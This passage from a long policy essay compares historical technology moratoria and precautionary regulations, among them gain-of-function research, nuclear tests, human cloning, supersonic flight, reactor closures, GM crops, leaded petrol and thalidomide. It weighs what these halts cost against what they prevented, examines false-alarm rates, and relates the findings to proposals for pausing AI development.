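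In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension, to last at least until officials had written a stricter policy, and gave them 120 days to write it. The resulting policy, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order. It keeps the suspension in place until agencies have issued guidance and set up the new review system. Their deadlines run from mid-October 2026, for creating a review body, to mid-January 2027. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported in September that forty projects suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, were to remain on hold.

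Some of the suspended work may never restart with federal money. The policy bans funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, if the results could seriously harm society. A proposal that might fall under the ban goes to the review body, which should give its recommendation within 90 days. But the body's task is to check that a project is outside the ban, so it cannot approve one that falls under it. The White House science office must review the whole policy at least every four years.

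In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the banned categories are too broad and will hinder responses to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control of such work, told reporters that the policy could be too lax or too strict.

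Even so, the policy is looser than the strict halting rule. It defines research with dangerous potential as research that experts would expect to go wrong with a "non-trivial likelihood", so outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely do not count. It also has something like Hooker's disaster clause, because agency heads can ask for an expedited review within 30 days during a declared health emergency or when national security requires it. The same field has thus had one short moratorium and, a decade later, a suspension that is turning partly into a ban.

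### Nuclear tests

On 31 October 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks in Geneva on a treaty to end nuclear tests. President Eisenhower had offered to stop American tests for a year from that date if the Soviet Union also stopped, and to renew the halt each year if the negotiators made progress on inspection. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November, and then all three countries stopped.

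The American commitment to halt nuclear tests expired at the end of 1959. Eisenhower announced that the country was free to resume testing but did not order any. The Soviet Union broke the halt on 1 September 1961, and the United States resumed testing underground two weeks later. In October the Soviets set off the largest bomb ever exploded. The moratorium had lasted 34 months, and the negotiators had still not agreed on inspections.

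Barnett treats the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty as making this moratorium permanent law. The history fits his division badly, because the moratorium had covered every kind of test and had collapsed two years earlier. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect without inspectors. It left underground tests legal because the governments could not agree on how to verify a ban on them. The lasting ban therefore covered only tests that governments could check, and it began as a new agreement.

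A later American halt comes closer to what Barnett had in mind. In 1992 Congress stopped nuclear tests for nine months and allowed a limited number afterwards. President Clinton extended the halt in 1993 instead of resuming tests, and later presidents have kept it in place for more than 30 years.

### Cloning and heritable genome editing

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. That year California banned the cloning of human beings for five years and arranged for an advisory committee to study the subject. In January 2002 the committee recommended a ban on cloning to produce children, and the legislature made the ban permanent before the five years were up. The temporary ban served its purpose of giving experts time to study the question, but it was never lifted.

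Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos so that a person's descendants may inherit the change. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited. The following March, 18 researchers and ethicists from seven countries called for a moratorium on all such births, which they suggested might last about five years, until there was an international framework for governing them. In April more than 60 specialists asked for a binding global moratorium "until serious scientific, societal, and ethical concerns are fully addressed", according to Inside Precision Medicine's *Alliance for Regenerative Medicine Joins Consensus Against Germline Gene Editing*.

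Supporters of the same moratorium wanted different things from it. The geneticist Eric Lander, lead author of the March proposal, stressed that a moratorium was not the goal. The Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group, explained in *Moratorium on Germline Gains Momentum* that it supported his call because it believed careful deliberation would lead to a permanent ban. If such a moratorium took effect, its supporters would disagree about whether the condition for lifting it had been met.

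No worldwide moratorium followed, and a patchwork of national laws prevents edited births instead. In the United States, Congress has used its annual spending laws since December 2015 to stop the FDA from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The ban expires every year, and Congress has kept renewing it. A House subcommittee dropped the clause in 2019, and the full committee restored it within weeks.

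A five-year moratorium starting from the 2019 proposal would have ended in 2024. In May 2025 three organisations representing the gene and cell therapy field called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable human genome editing. One of them, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, cited weak evidence of safety, the small number of patients who would need the technique now that other therapies are improving, and the lack of ethical consensus (ISCT, 2025). The three groups repeated the call in November 2025 after news that companies wanted to offer heritable editing (ISCT, *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing*, 2025).

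Debate over heritable gene editing has continued as the science has advanced. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reports that researchers have used a newer and often more accurate technique on human embryos. The bioethicists Peter Sykora and Arthur Caplan argue that methods for undoing an edit weaken the traditional case for prohibition (*Reversible Germline Editing Framework Challenges Traditional Ethical*, 2026). Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson have called for enforceable international rules in response to the prospect of clinical use (*Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances*, 2026).

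South Africa's health research ethics council withdrew a section on heritable genome editing from its guidelines in 2025, after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected. In October 2026 a national dialogue in Pretoria discussed whether the country should ever allow such editing, and for what purposes (Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026)).

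### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves, which people on the ground may hear as a loud boom. In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flights over the United States, except those it authorised individually. Researchers at the time could not identify a level of boom that the public would accept. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency also said then that its concern was the boom, not the speed, and that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. It kept the individual authorisations partly so that a future aircraft could demonstrate this.

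That was an expectation about when the ban might end, but nobody had a duty to check whether it had been met. Between 1986 and 2008 the FAA considered take-off and landing noise standards for supersonic aircraft several times, and left the ban in place each time. In 2012 NASA flight-tested a technique in which a pilot flies only slightly faster than sound at high altitude, so that the warmer air below bends the shock waves back upwards. The FAA now cites that work in support of its new limit.

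The push to end the ban came from outside the FAA. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to repeal it by 3 December. The FAA published its proposal on 2 July 2026, seven months after that deadline, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The proposal would let operators fly supersonically if they showed that the boom's pressure at the surface would stay below 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde. The FAA aims to finish the rules by mid-2027, according to Weitering (2026), *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land*. The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would require the change.

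The table sets these cases side by side.

| Halt | Trigger | Release condition | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Suspected hazards of two types of experiment | A conference to assess the risks | 7 months | Work resumed under containment rules, which officials later relaxed |
| US gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Laboratory accidents and fear of a pandemic | A new review policy | 3 years 2 months | Funding resumed with an extra review |
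| US gain-of-function funding, 2025 | Presidential order | A new policy, then its implementation | Over a year | Part banned, part subject to review |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Start of treaty talks | One-year terms, renewable with progress on inspection | 34 months | Soviet Union resumed testing; partial ban in 1963 |
| Human cloning in California, 1997 | Cloning of a sheep | Expiry after five years | Under five years | Permanent ban |
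| Edited embryos in the US, 2015 | New editing methods | Expiry every year | Renewed repeatedly | Still banned in practice |
| Supersonic flight over the US, 1973 | Sonic booms | None, though the FAA expected better technology | Over 50 years | Repeal under way |

### Has a committee ever waited and then said yes?

The economist Robin Hanson opposes an AI pause partly because he doubts that those in charge of it would end it. On his blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that people have blocked big changes and that outside forces have later unblocked them. But he says he has seen no committee with the power to wait until a change seems good and only then allow it. In his view, such bodies typically block change indefinitely.

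The supersonic ban fits Hanson's description well. The FAA had the power to allow quiet supersonic flight later, but it acted only when a president told it to.

Asilomar is a weaker counterexample than it first appears, because the scientists who met there had no legal authority and many of them wanted to use the technique themselves. The committee that NIH set up to advise on recombinant DNA is a stronger one. Its guidelines prohibited some experiments and put conditions on others, and officials loosened them over several years as evidence accumulated. But the committee only advised. NIH's director made the decisions, which bound only the laboratories that NIH funded. The Cambridge board approved the research after waiting and studying it, but its decision covered only one city.

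The gain-of-function review of 2017 is another near-example of a moratorium lifted when its conditions were met. A standing group could hold up each dangerous experiment until it was satisfied, and it approved some. But the group judged single projects, and officials had ended the general pause before it approved any. Its successor under the 2026 policy has less freedom to approve experiments.

Mitochondrial donation in Britain is a closer case. The technique replaces faulty DNA in the mitochondria, the energy-producing parts of a mother's egg cells, so it changes what children inherit. British law banned it in clinics. In 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to permit it, and a panel of experts reviewed the evidence in 2011, 2013 and 2014, asking for further experiments along the way. Parliament approved the technique in 2015. The fertility regulator waited for one more review before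 it licensed a clinic in 2017, and in 2025 doctors reported the births of eight children.

The FDA also relaxed its restrictions on genetic tests, one of Barnett's short moratoria, after their condition was met. In 2013 the agency told 23andMe to stop selling its health reports until the company had authorisation. 23andMe supplied evidence, and the FDA allowed one test in 2015 and reports on ten diseases in 2017.

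So Hanson's claim is false if it is about committees in general. A fair reading is that he meant only big changes, and these were small. None of the counterexamples involves a body with power over a whole industry in every country, which the draft AI treaty would need. But on that reading the claim is supported by very few cases, because governments have hardly ever given a committee that kind of power.

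### What separates short halts from lasting ones

Stating a condition for lifting a moratorium seems to help if the people in charge can carry it out. Scientists could hold a conference in 1975, and officials could write a review policy by 2017, but nobody could certify that all serious concerns about edited babies had been "fully addressed". However, people can hold a conference or write a policy without learning whether the activity is safe. The 2025 suspension is a further warning, because officials met the original condition by writing a policy and then used that policy to add new conditions.

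Expiry dates have often failed to end moratoria. California replaced its five-year ban with a permanent one, Congress renews its one-year ban on edited embryos, and a halt to nuclear tests that was due to last nine months lasted for decades. Germany suspended its oldest reactors for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and then decided to close all of its reactors. The 1974 halt and the 2014 pause had no expiry dates, yet both ended. An expiry date means someone has to decide again, but this matters only if they might have changed their mind. Renewing a ban takes almost no effort when it is one clause in a spending law.

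Who can lift a moratorium also matters. The scientists at Asilomar and the officials at NIH could end their own halts, but lifting a ban in a statute takes a legislative majority, and lifting one in a treaty takes the agreement of other governments. The people who ended the short halts were also close to the research, which probably made them quicker to see its value and possibly slower to see its dangers.

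The record of which moratoria were lifted best fits what researchers wanted. Biologists badly wanted to return to recombinant DNA research, and many virologists wanted to return to gain-of-function work. Almost no reputable scientist wanted to clone a baby, and the strongest recent calls against heritable editing come from the gene therapy field itself. After Concorde, few companies were trying to build supersonic airliners, and the ban on supersonic flight over land came under serious pressure once new firms such as Boom Supersonic were flying test aircraft.

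AI proposals combine these features in ways no past case did. AI companies want to keep going at least as much as the biologists of 1974 did, which suggests that a halt would be short. But the Statement on Superintelligence makes scientific consensus and public support conditions for lifting its ban, much like the conditions on heritable editing. The Sanders-Casar pause resembles the 2014 funding pause because officials could end it by hiring staff and writing rules. David Manheim, another participant in the 2023 debate, doubted that a restriction would stay in force indefinitely once people agreed it was irrelevant. The supersonic ban partly supports his view, though a company would have had to wait decades for that agreement.

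This evidence comes from a handful of cases. Three of Barnett's six examples are lasting bans. Even if the six were a random sample of past moratoria, the 95% confidence interval for the share of lasting bans would run from 12% to 88%. They are instead the famous cases, most of them concern biology, and several took place in the same country under the same agencies. With so few cases, we can't tell whether researchers' wishes matter in themselves or only go along with useful research and friendly officials. The count also depends on when it is made, since the supersonic ban would have counted as permanent in 2020.

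## What did past restrictions cost, and what harm did they prevent?

To judge whether a moratorium did any good, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it, since its length is no guide. They can do this by comparing places that made different decisions or by modeling a world without the restriction.

### Closed reactors in Japan and Germany

Reactors supplied about 30% of Japan's electricity before the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011. By May 2012 every reactor in the country had stopped. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead and raised prices by as much as 38% in some regions. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) compares regions and finds that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. It estimates at least 1,280 extra deaths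 from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities that contain 28% of Japan's population.

The paper compares the deaths it attributes to the shutdown with the roughly 1,230 that a newspaper attributed to the evacuation around the plant, and concludes that the shutdown killed more people than the accident. But the shutdown couldn't undo the accident. Its benefit was a lower risk of another one, which the comparison leaves out.

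The government also urged people to save electricity, and *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that these campaigns raised deaths on very hot days because people used less air conditioning. Some of the deaths that Neidell and his colleagues attribute to prices may therefore have been caused by the campaigns. This matters little for the total, since the campaigns were also a response to the shutdown. It matters more that the deaths came from unheated homes, because the government might have prevented many of them by paying old people's winter electricity bills while the reactors were closed.

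Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and the rest by 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) used a machine-learning model trained on hourly power plant records to predict which plants would have run if the closed reactors had stayed open. It found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The 2019 working paper estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from some 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The published version estimated €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Electricity prices also rose, so most producers made more money at consumers' expense, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*.

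Those deaths were estimated from the extra pollution and from other studies of how pollution affects mortality, and each life was then given a money value. The large revision between versions suggests that the results depend heavily on such choices.

A rough calculation shows what the closures would have had to prevent to be worth €3 billion a year. The worldwide record is one damaged reactor core in about 4,000 reactor-years, so ten reactors, the number Germany had closed by the end of 2017, would have one such accident in 400 years. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen, then about €180 billion. The expected saving from closing ten reactors is therefore

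€180 billion ÷ 400 = €0.45 billion a year

For the phase-out to break even, accidents would have to be about 7 to 18 times as likely or as costly as the calculation assumes. Someone could believe this, for example because they think money is a poor measure of losing a region that people can't return to. But the calculation already favors the closures, because the worldwide record includes Chernobyl, a Soviet design that Germany never licensed, and because the accident at Three Mile Island cost far less than Fukushima.

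Critics sometimes blame precaution for the decline in American reactor construction, which had other causes. The risk analyst John Graham argued that precaution after Three Mile Island in 1979 stopped reactor construction and left the country dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, reply that the decline began earlier. By late 1975, American utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine, mostly because borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecast. Blaming the precautionary principle for all the later pollution from coal would therefore overstate the harm it caused.

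### Europe's missing crops

The European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops from late 1998 to 2004. For most of the time since then, its farmers have been able to grow only one, an insect-resistant maize planted mainly in Spain. Since 2015, member governments have also been able to ban farmers from growing an approved crop without showing that it is unsafe.

Park and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of the EU Regulatory Constraint of Transgenic Crops on Farm Income*, estimated that European farmers would earn €443 million to €929 million more a year if they could plant GM maize, cotton, soya, oilseed rape and sugar beet wherever doing so would help. That is a lot of money for farmers but about €1 to €2 a year for each EU resident, which may help explain why voters have tolerated the restrictions for so long.

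The estimate by Park and colleagues assumes that the crops would perform in Europe roughly as they have elsewhere. Klümper and Qaim (2014) combined 147 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops* and found that, on average, adopting such crops raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68%, and cut pesticide use by 37%. But the gains were larger in poor countries than in rich ones, where farmers already control pests well, so the averages exaggerate what Europe has lost. The estimate also omits effects outside farming. Kovak, Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim (2022) calculated in *Genetically Modified Crops Support Climate Change Mitigation* that European planting could save the equivalent of 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Most of that saving would come from higher European yields, which would reduce the pressure to clear land in other countries. Both the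 yield increase and its effect on land clearing are modelled, so the figure is uncertain.

Critics of European policy say that it also made African governments more hesitant. Wesseler and colleagues (2017), in *Foregone Benefits of Important Food Crop Improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa*, estimated that each year's delay in approving an insect-resistant cowpea in Nigeria would lead to between 100 and 3,000 deaths. That is a 30-fold range, and it is unknown how much of any delay Europe caused.

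There is little evidence that GM restrictions prevented harm, because researchers have not found that approved GM foods harm the people who eat them. Studies of past harvests could not show whether the restrictions protected against the rare catastrophe that Taleb fears.

### Asbestos and leaded petrol

The best-known evidence that governments act too late comes from two reports by the European Environment Agency, an EU body. The first, published in 2001, examined whether governments could have acted sooner on selected hazards to workers, public health and the environment. The second, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added further cases, including leaded petrol.

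Asbestos, a fibrous, fire-resistant mineral, had the longest delay. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that its sharp dust was harming workers. Britain regulated the dust in some factories from 1931. The epidemiologist Richard Doll linked asbestos to lung cancer in 1955, and doctors in South Africa linked it to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, in 1960. Britain didn't ban the last type until 1999. Mesothelioma usually takes decades to appear, so people exposed in the 1960s and 1970s were still dying then.

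A Dutch study tried to estimate the harm caused by delaying a ban on asbestos. The Netherlands banned it in 1993, and the government expected 52,600 victims between 1969 and 2030, along with €30 billion in building and compensation costs. According to the study, a ban in 1965, when the link with mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have prevented about 34,000 of those cases and saved €19 billion. This is the strongest kind of evidence for precaution, because it estimates the harm done by waiting for proof. However, the study chose 1965 with hindsight. Dutch officials at the time would also have had plausible suspicions about other substances, and a rule that banned asbestos would have banned some of those too.

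American oil companies began adding tetraethyl lead to petrol in 1923 because it stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning after an accident at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. The manufacturer suspended sales in May 1925 while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General studied the danger. The committee had about seven months to compare garage workers and drivers who used leaded petrol with others who did not. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might cause harm and asked the government to keep investigating. Sales resumed in 1926, the government did not follow up, and the lead industry paid for most of the research over the next four decades.

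As with several of the moratoria in the last section, the release condition for leaded petrol was met without settling whether the product was safe. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood*, estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points to leaded petrol, an average of 2.6 each. They combined records of blood lead with earlier studies of lead and intelligence, so the figure depends on those studies having separated the effect of lead from that of poverty. Even a fifth of that loss would be enormous for a fuel additive that had substitutes.

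The agency's cases show how bad a miss can be but not how often misses happen. Hansen and Tickner, who reviewed false alarms in a chapter of the 2013 report, write that every case in the first volume was a miss. That volume's editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of precautions that turned out to be unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable.

### The ozone layer and thalidomide

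Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had established that CFCs were causing the loss. They first agreed only to halve production by the end of the 1990s, then moved to a full phase-out in 1990, when the evidence was much stronger.

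In *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons Had Not Been Regulated?*, Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated 3% annual growth in production and found that 17% of the world's ozone would have been destroyed by 2020 and 67% by 2065. Van Dijk and colleagues (2013) calculated in *Skin Cancer Risks Avoided by the Montreal Protocol* that by 2030 the treaty would be preventing about 2 million cases of skin cancer a year, a reduction of 14%. A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated that the phase-out would cost $235 billion worldwide up to 2060 and avoid $459 billion in damage to fisheries, farming and materials, not counting any effect on health.

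The simulation for 2065 assumes that CFC production grows 3% a year, which multiplies it tenfold between 1987 and 2065. People would hardly have kept increasing production as sunlight became dangerous, so the simulation is not a forecast. The treaty's true benefit is the difference between acting in 1987 and acting later in a panic. That benefit is smaller than the simulation implies, and nobody can simulate it with much confidence. It is probably still much larger than the cost, because CFCs remain in the atmosphere for decades after emissions stop.

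The success of the Montreal Protocol supports precaution but not the strict halting rule. Governments had evidence of a specific mechanism and a measured loss of ozone, and they gave manufacturers years to adjust and exempted essential uses such as asthma inhalers.

American drug law in 1960 was closer to a general rule about proof. A company had to submit evidence of safety, but it could begin sales after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. That September, Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer, considered the evidence inadequate. Each time Merrell submitted the application, she asked for more evidence, which restarted the 60 days. She then read a British report that the drug could damage nerves, and in May 1961 she asked whether it was safe in pregnancy. German doctors linked the drug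 to severe birth defects that November. Worldwide, more than 10,000 affected children were born. Officials found 17 in the United States, some born to mothers who had received samples that Merrell had distributed for trials.

About 2,000 affected babies were born in Britain, where the drug was on sale for some 44 months. Merrell had planned to launch it in March 1961, about nine months before the German company withdrew it. If Americans, who were about 3.5 times as numerous, had taken it at the British rate for those nine months, the number of affected babies would have been about

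2,000 × 3.5 × 9 ÷ 44 ≈ 1,400

This crude figure ignores the time a new drug takes to come into wide use, but also the possibility that an American launch would have delayed the discovery.

When Kelsey first objected to thalidomide, she had no evidence that it harmed unborn children. She demanded better evidence of safety in general, and this protected people from a danger that nobody had yet described. A rule that puts the burden of proof on the company can guard against unknown dangers because it doesn't require a specific suspicion first.

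The refusal also led Congress in 1962 to abolish automatic approval and require companies to prove that new drugs worked. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, by the economist Sam Peltzman (1973), found that the number of new drugs per year then fell by more than half, and estimated that the law harmed patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their prescriptions. Other researchers objected that the decline had begun before 1962 and also occurred in countries that hadn't changed their laws. How much of the decline the law caused is still disputed, but that part belongs in the same account as the 1,400 babies, because the same standard of proof led to both.

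### Four false alarms out of 88

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) is the study of 88 alleged false alarms that the OECD cites. The researchers compiled the list by searching the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and by interviewing experts in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. For each case they consulted international scientific panels first, then national ones, and then journals. Hansen and Tickner's chapter presents the same analysis in more detail.

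They counted a case as a false alarm if regulators had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which they defined as 67% or more, that the risk didn't exist. Their list sorts the 88 as follows:

| Category | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain, ozone loss, second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms, acrylamide in food |
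| Alarm without regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer, the MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Nuclear power, hair dyes and cancer |
| Trade-off between risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, southern corn leaf blight |

The usual figure of 4 out of 88 is therefore correct. The four cases are less alike than the number suggests.

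In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus that resembled the one of 1918, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. The programme reached 40 million people before officials suspended it in December, after reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease occurred in about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The epidemic never came, and the government spent over $100 million on the programme and paid $83 million in compensation.

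Saccharin is an artificial sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats. The United States required a warning label on it from 1977 until research indicated that the cancer mechanism in rats did not operate in humans. In 1968, American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon, a treatment that kills bacteria, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. They approved few new uses of irradiation until the 1980s, by which time expert committees had found irradiated food safe to eat. In 1971, the US Department of Agriculture decided to have farmers plant more corn because it expected a plant disease, corn blight, to return and destroy much of the harvest. The disease returned but did far less damage than the year before.

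Two of the four cases were not restrictions on a technology, since the swine flu programme was a hurried mass vaccination and the corn decision was an order to plant more. Saccharin stayed on sale with a label. Only irradiation resembles a halt, and the benefits lost there are unclear because many consumers did not want irradiated food even after regulators allowed it. One American estimate was that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year. The review therefore contains almost no evidence on how often governments have stopped something harmless, which is the error that worries opponents of a halting rule.

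Hansen and Tickner defend some of the four decisions. They argue that even with hindsight it isn't obvious that Ford was wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. That is reasonable, because a decision can be good even if the alarm turns out to be false. But one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, which would have avoided most of the harm. Officials rejected this because distribution would take too long, apparently without discussing it openly in committee.

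### What the review can support

The 88 cases are accusations, and most come from a few authors who thought regulation excessive. One source, the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, includes exaggerated small risks as well as cases with no risk. If few of the accusations are justified, that is evidence about the critics' accuracy. Estimating how often precautionary rules address risks that aren't real would require a list of all such rules, including those nobody complained about.

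Hansen and Tickner suggest that some accusations were part of a strategy in which companies recruited experts to cast doubt on evidence against their products. This would explain why acid rain and ozone loss are on the list, since the evidence for both was strong. It also means the list contains many weak accusations, so the low share of confirmed ones partly reflects how careless the accusers were.

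The number of false alarms also depends on the burden of proof. In the review, a case counts as a false alarm only if there is high confidence that the product was harmless, so uncertain cases are excluded. The largest category, with 32 cases, consists of risks that nobody has confirmed or ruled out. Evidence of harmlessness is hard to obtain. Hansen and Tickner point out that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. A reviewer who presumed products harmless until shown otherwise could report dozens of false alarms from the same 88 cases.

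Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also criticizes the category of real risks. He argues that the reviewers called some risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. In some cases, he says, they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, and in others they took a statistical association for a proven cause. They also counted a company's contamination of its own product as a reason to call a risk real, as when benzene got into Perrier's mineral water. Cox thinks that criteria like these would hide false alarms even if there were many. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but are confident that the literature contains few genuine false alarms.

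Their own explanation for the small number of false alarms is the best reason not to judge a stricter rule by it. They argue that agencies have long tried to avoid false alarms, that courts and cost-benefit requirements slow agencies down, and that a suspected hazard seldom leads to swift action unless severe harm is imminent. Regulators who need a lot of evidence before they act will raise few false alarms but miss more real hazards. The strict halting rule requires no evidence of danger, so its false-alarm rate would be much higher than the one they found, however the 88 cases are sorted.

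The 2007 review's conclusion that worry about false alarms is not a reasonable argument against applying the precautionary principle in future goes further than its evidence supports. The review does undermine the narrower claim that history is full of well-documented cases in which precautionary regulators acted against risks that did not exist. Critics had every reason to present their best examples, and most of those did not hold up.

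### The half of the record that nobody sees

Japanese death certificates don't list electricity prices as a cause of death, so economists needed data from 21 cities to find the deaths that followed when reactor closures raised those prices. Losses are even harder to trace when the product never existed. A farmer can notice a crop that neighbours across a border are growing, but not one that a seed company decided against developing because it expected regulators to reject it.

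Successful precautions are overlooked in the same way, and the better one works, the easier it is to mistake for a false alarm. Ozone loss is on the list of 88 because critics writing in 1994 saw no catastrophe and inferred that there had been no threat. If the Surgeon General's committee had banned leaded petrol in 1926, children would have grown up with less lead in their blood, and a historian would probably now cite the ban as a panic over five deaths in a refinery.

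Hansen and Tickner argue that false alarms tend to be less serious than misses because officials can correct them quickly and because they can stimulate innovation, as when saccharin's troubles encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners. But the label stayed on saccharin until 2000, 23 years after the decision, and irradiation was delayed about 15 years. The innovation argument also leaves out what else the chemists who developed the new sweeteners might have worked on.

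The two biases point in opposite directions, but they don't necessarily cancel out. The size of each is unknown, and which is larger probably varies with the technology. Both are fairly well understood for drugs, but for a reactor nobody built or a pesticide nobody sold, a researcher may have nothing to measure for either bias.

The best way to estimate what a restriction cost or prevented is to compare places that made different decisions about the same product. Europe's experience with thalidomide shows what the drug would have done in the United States, and American experience with GM crops gives a rough idea of what they would have done in Europe. A worldwide restriction removes this comparison, which is why estimates of the Montreal Protocol's benefits rely on simulations. A worldwide halt to AI training would remove it too, and people arguing about the results would have even less evidence.

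### Can anyone state an overall rate of false alarms?

Counts of false alarms differ by a factor of nine, depending on what researchers count. Mazur, an engineer and sociologist, reviewed 31 public controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971, which another researcher had listed in 1977. With about 30 years of further knowledge, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*.

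| Count | False alarms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All 88 accusations | 4 | 5% |
| The 32 accusations classed as real risks or false alarms | 4 | 13% |
| All 88, if every undecided case proved harmless | 36 | 41% |
| Mazur's 31 controversies | 13 | 42% |

Mazur's sample is better for estimating how often warnings are true, because the list was made before anyone could be sure how most of the cases would turn out. But it has only 31 cases, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 61%. He also counted warnings whether or not a regulator acted on them. His most useful finding is that warnings reaching the press from scientists working in the normal way at recognised institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. A review of his book in the journal *Choice* noted that nobody had done a comparable study of warnings that went unheeded and later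 proved true.

Neither count is enough to compare the policies. In the earlier example of 1,000 technologies, officials who used the test halted 10% of the safe ones, and 93% of the technologies they halted were safe. People call both numbers the false-alarm rate. A researcher would need a list of every harmless technology that regulators considered to calculate the first from history, and a list of every restriction to calculate the second. Neither list exists for all technologies, and an average across drugs, dams and food dyes would be little help in deciding about one of them.

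A rate makes more sense where one agency records every decision under one rule. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (Sacks et al., 2014) followed all 302 new drugs that companies first submitted to the FDA between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved half of them at the first attempt and another 71 later, for a total of 222. The median delay for those 71 was 435 days. Some of the delays were false alarms that kept a good drug from patients, but others gave companies time to correct a dose or run a trial that should have come first. Some of the 80 drugs that the FDA never approved might also have worked, but there are no patient records that could settle the question.

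Misses, where a regulator approves a drug that turns out to be unsafe, are easier to count. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) found that of 222 new treatments the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, companies withdrew three for safety reasons, and 71, including those three, had a withdrawal, a new serious warning or a safety alert. The miss rate is about 1% if only withdrawals count as mistakes, and 32% if new warnings and alerts count too. The rate depends on this definition even in one of the best-documented regulatory systems in the world, which has a fixed procedure and thousands of patients per decision.

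## Does AI belong in the same class as past technologies?

A regulator can learn about AI from reactors, crops and asbestos only if AI resembles them in relevant ways. The economist Robin Hanson thinks it does. In 2026 he argued that AI is one more large change in a long series, and that people who want to stop it need better evidence than they have offered.

### Hanson's argument

His reasoning has three steps:

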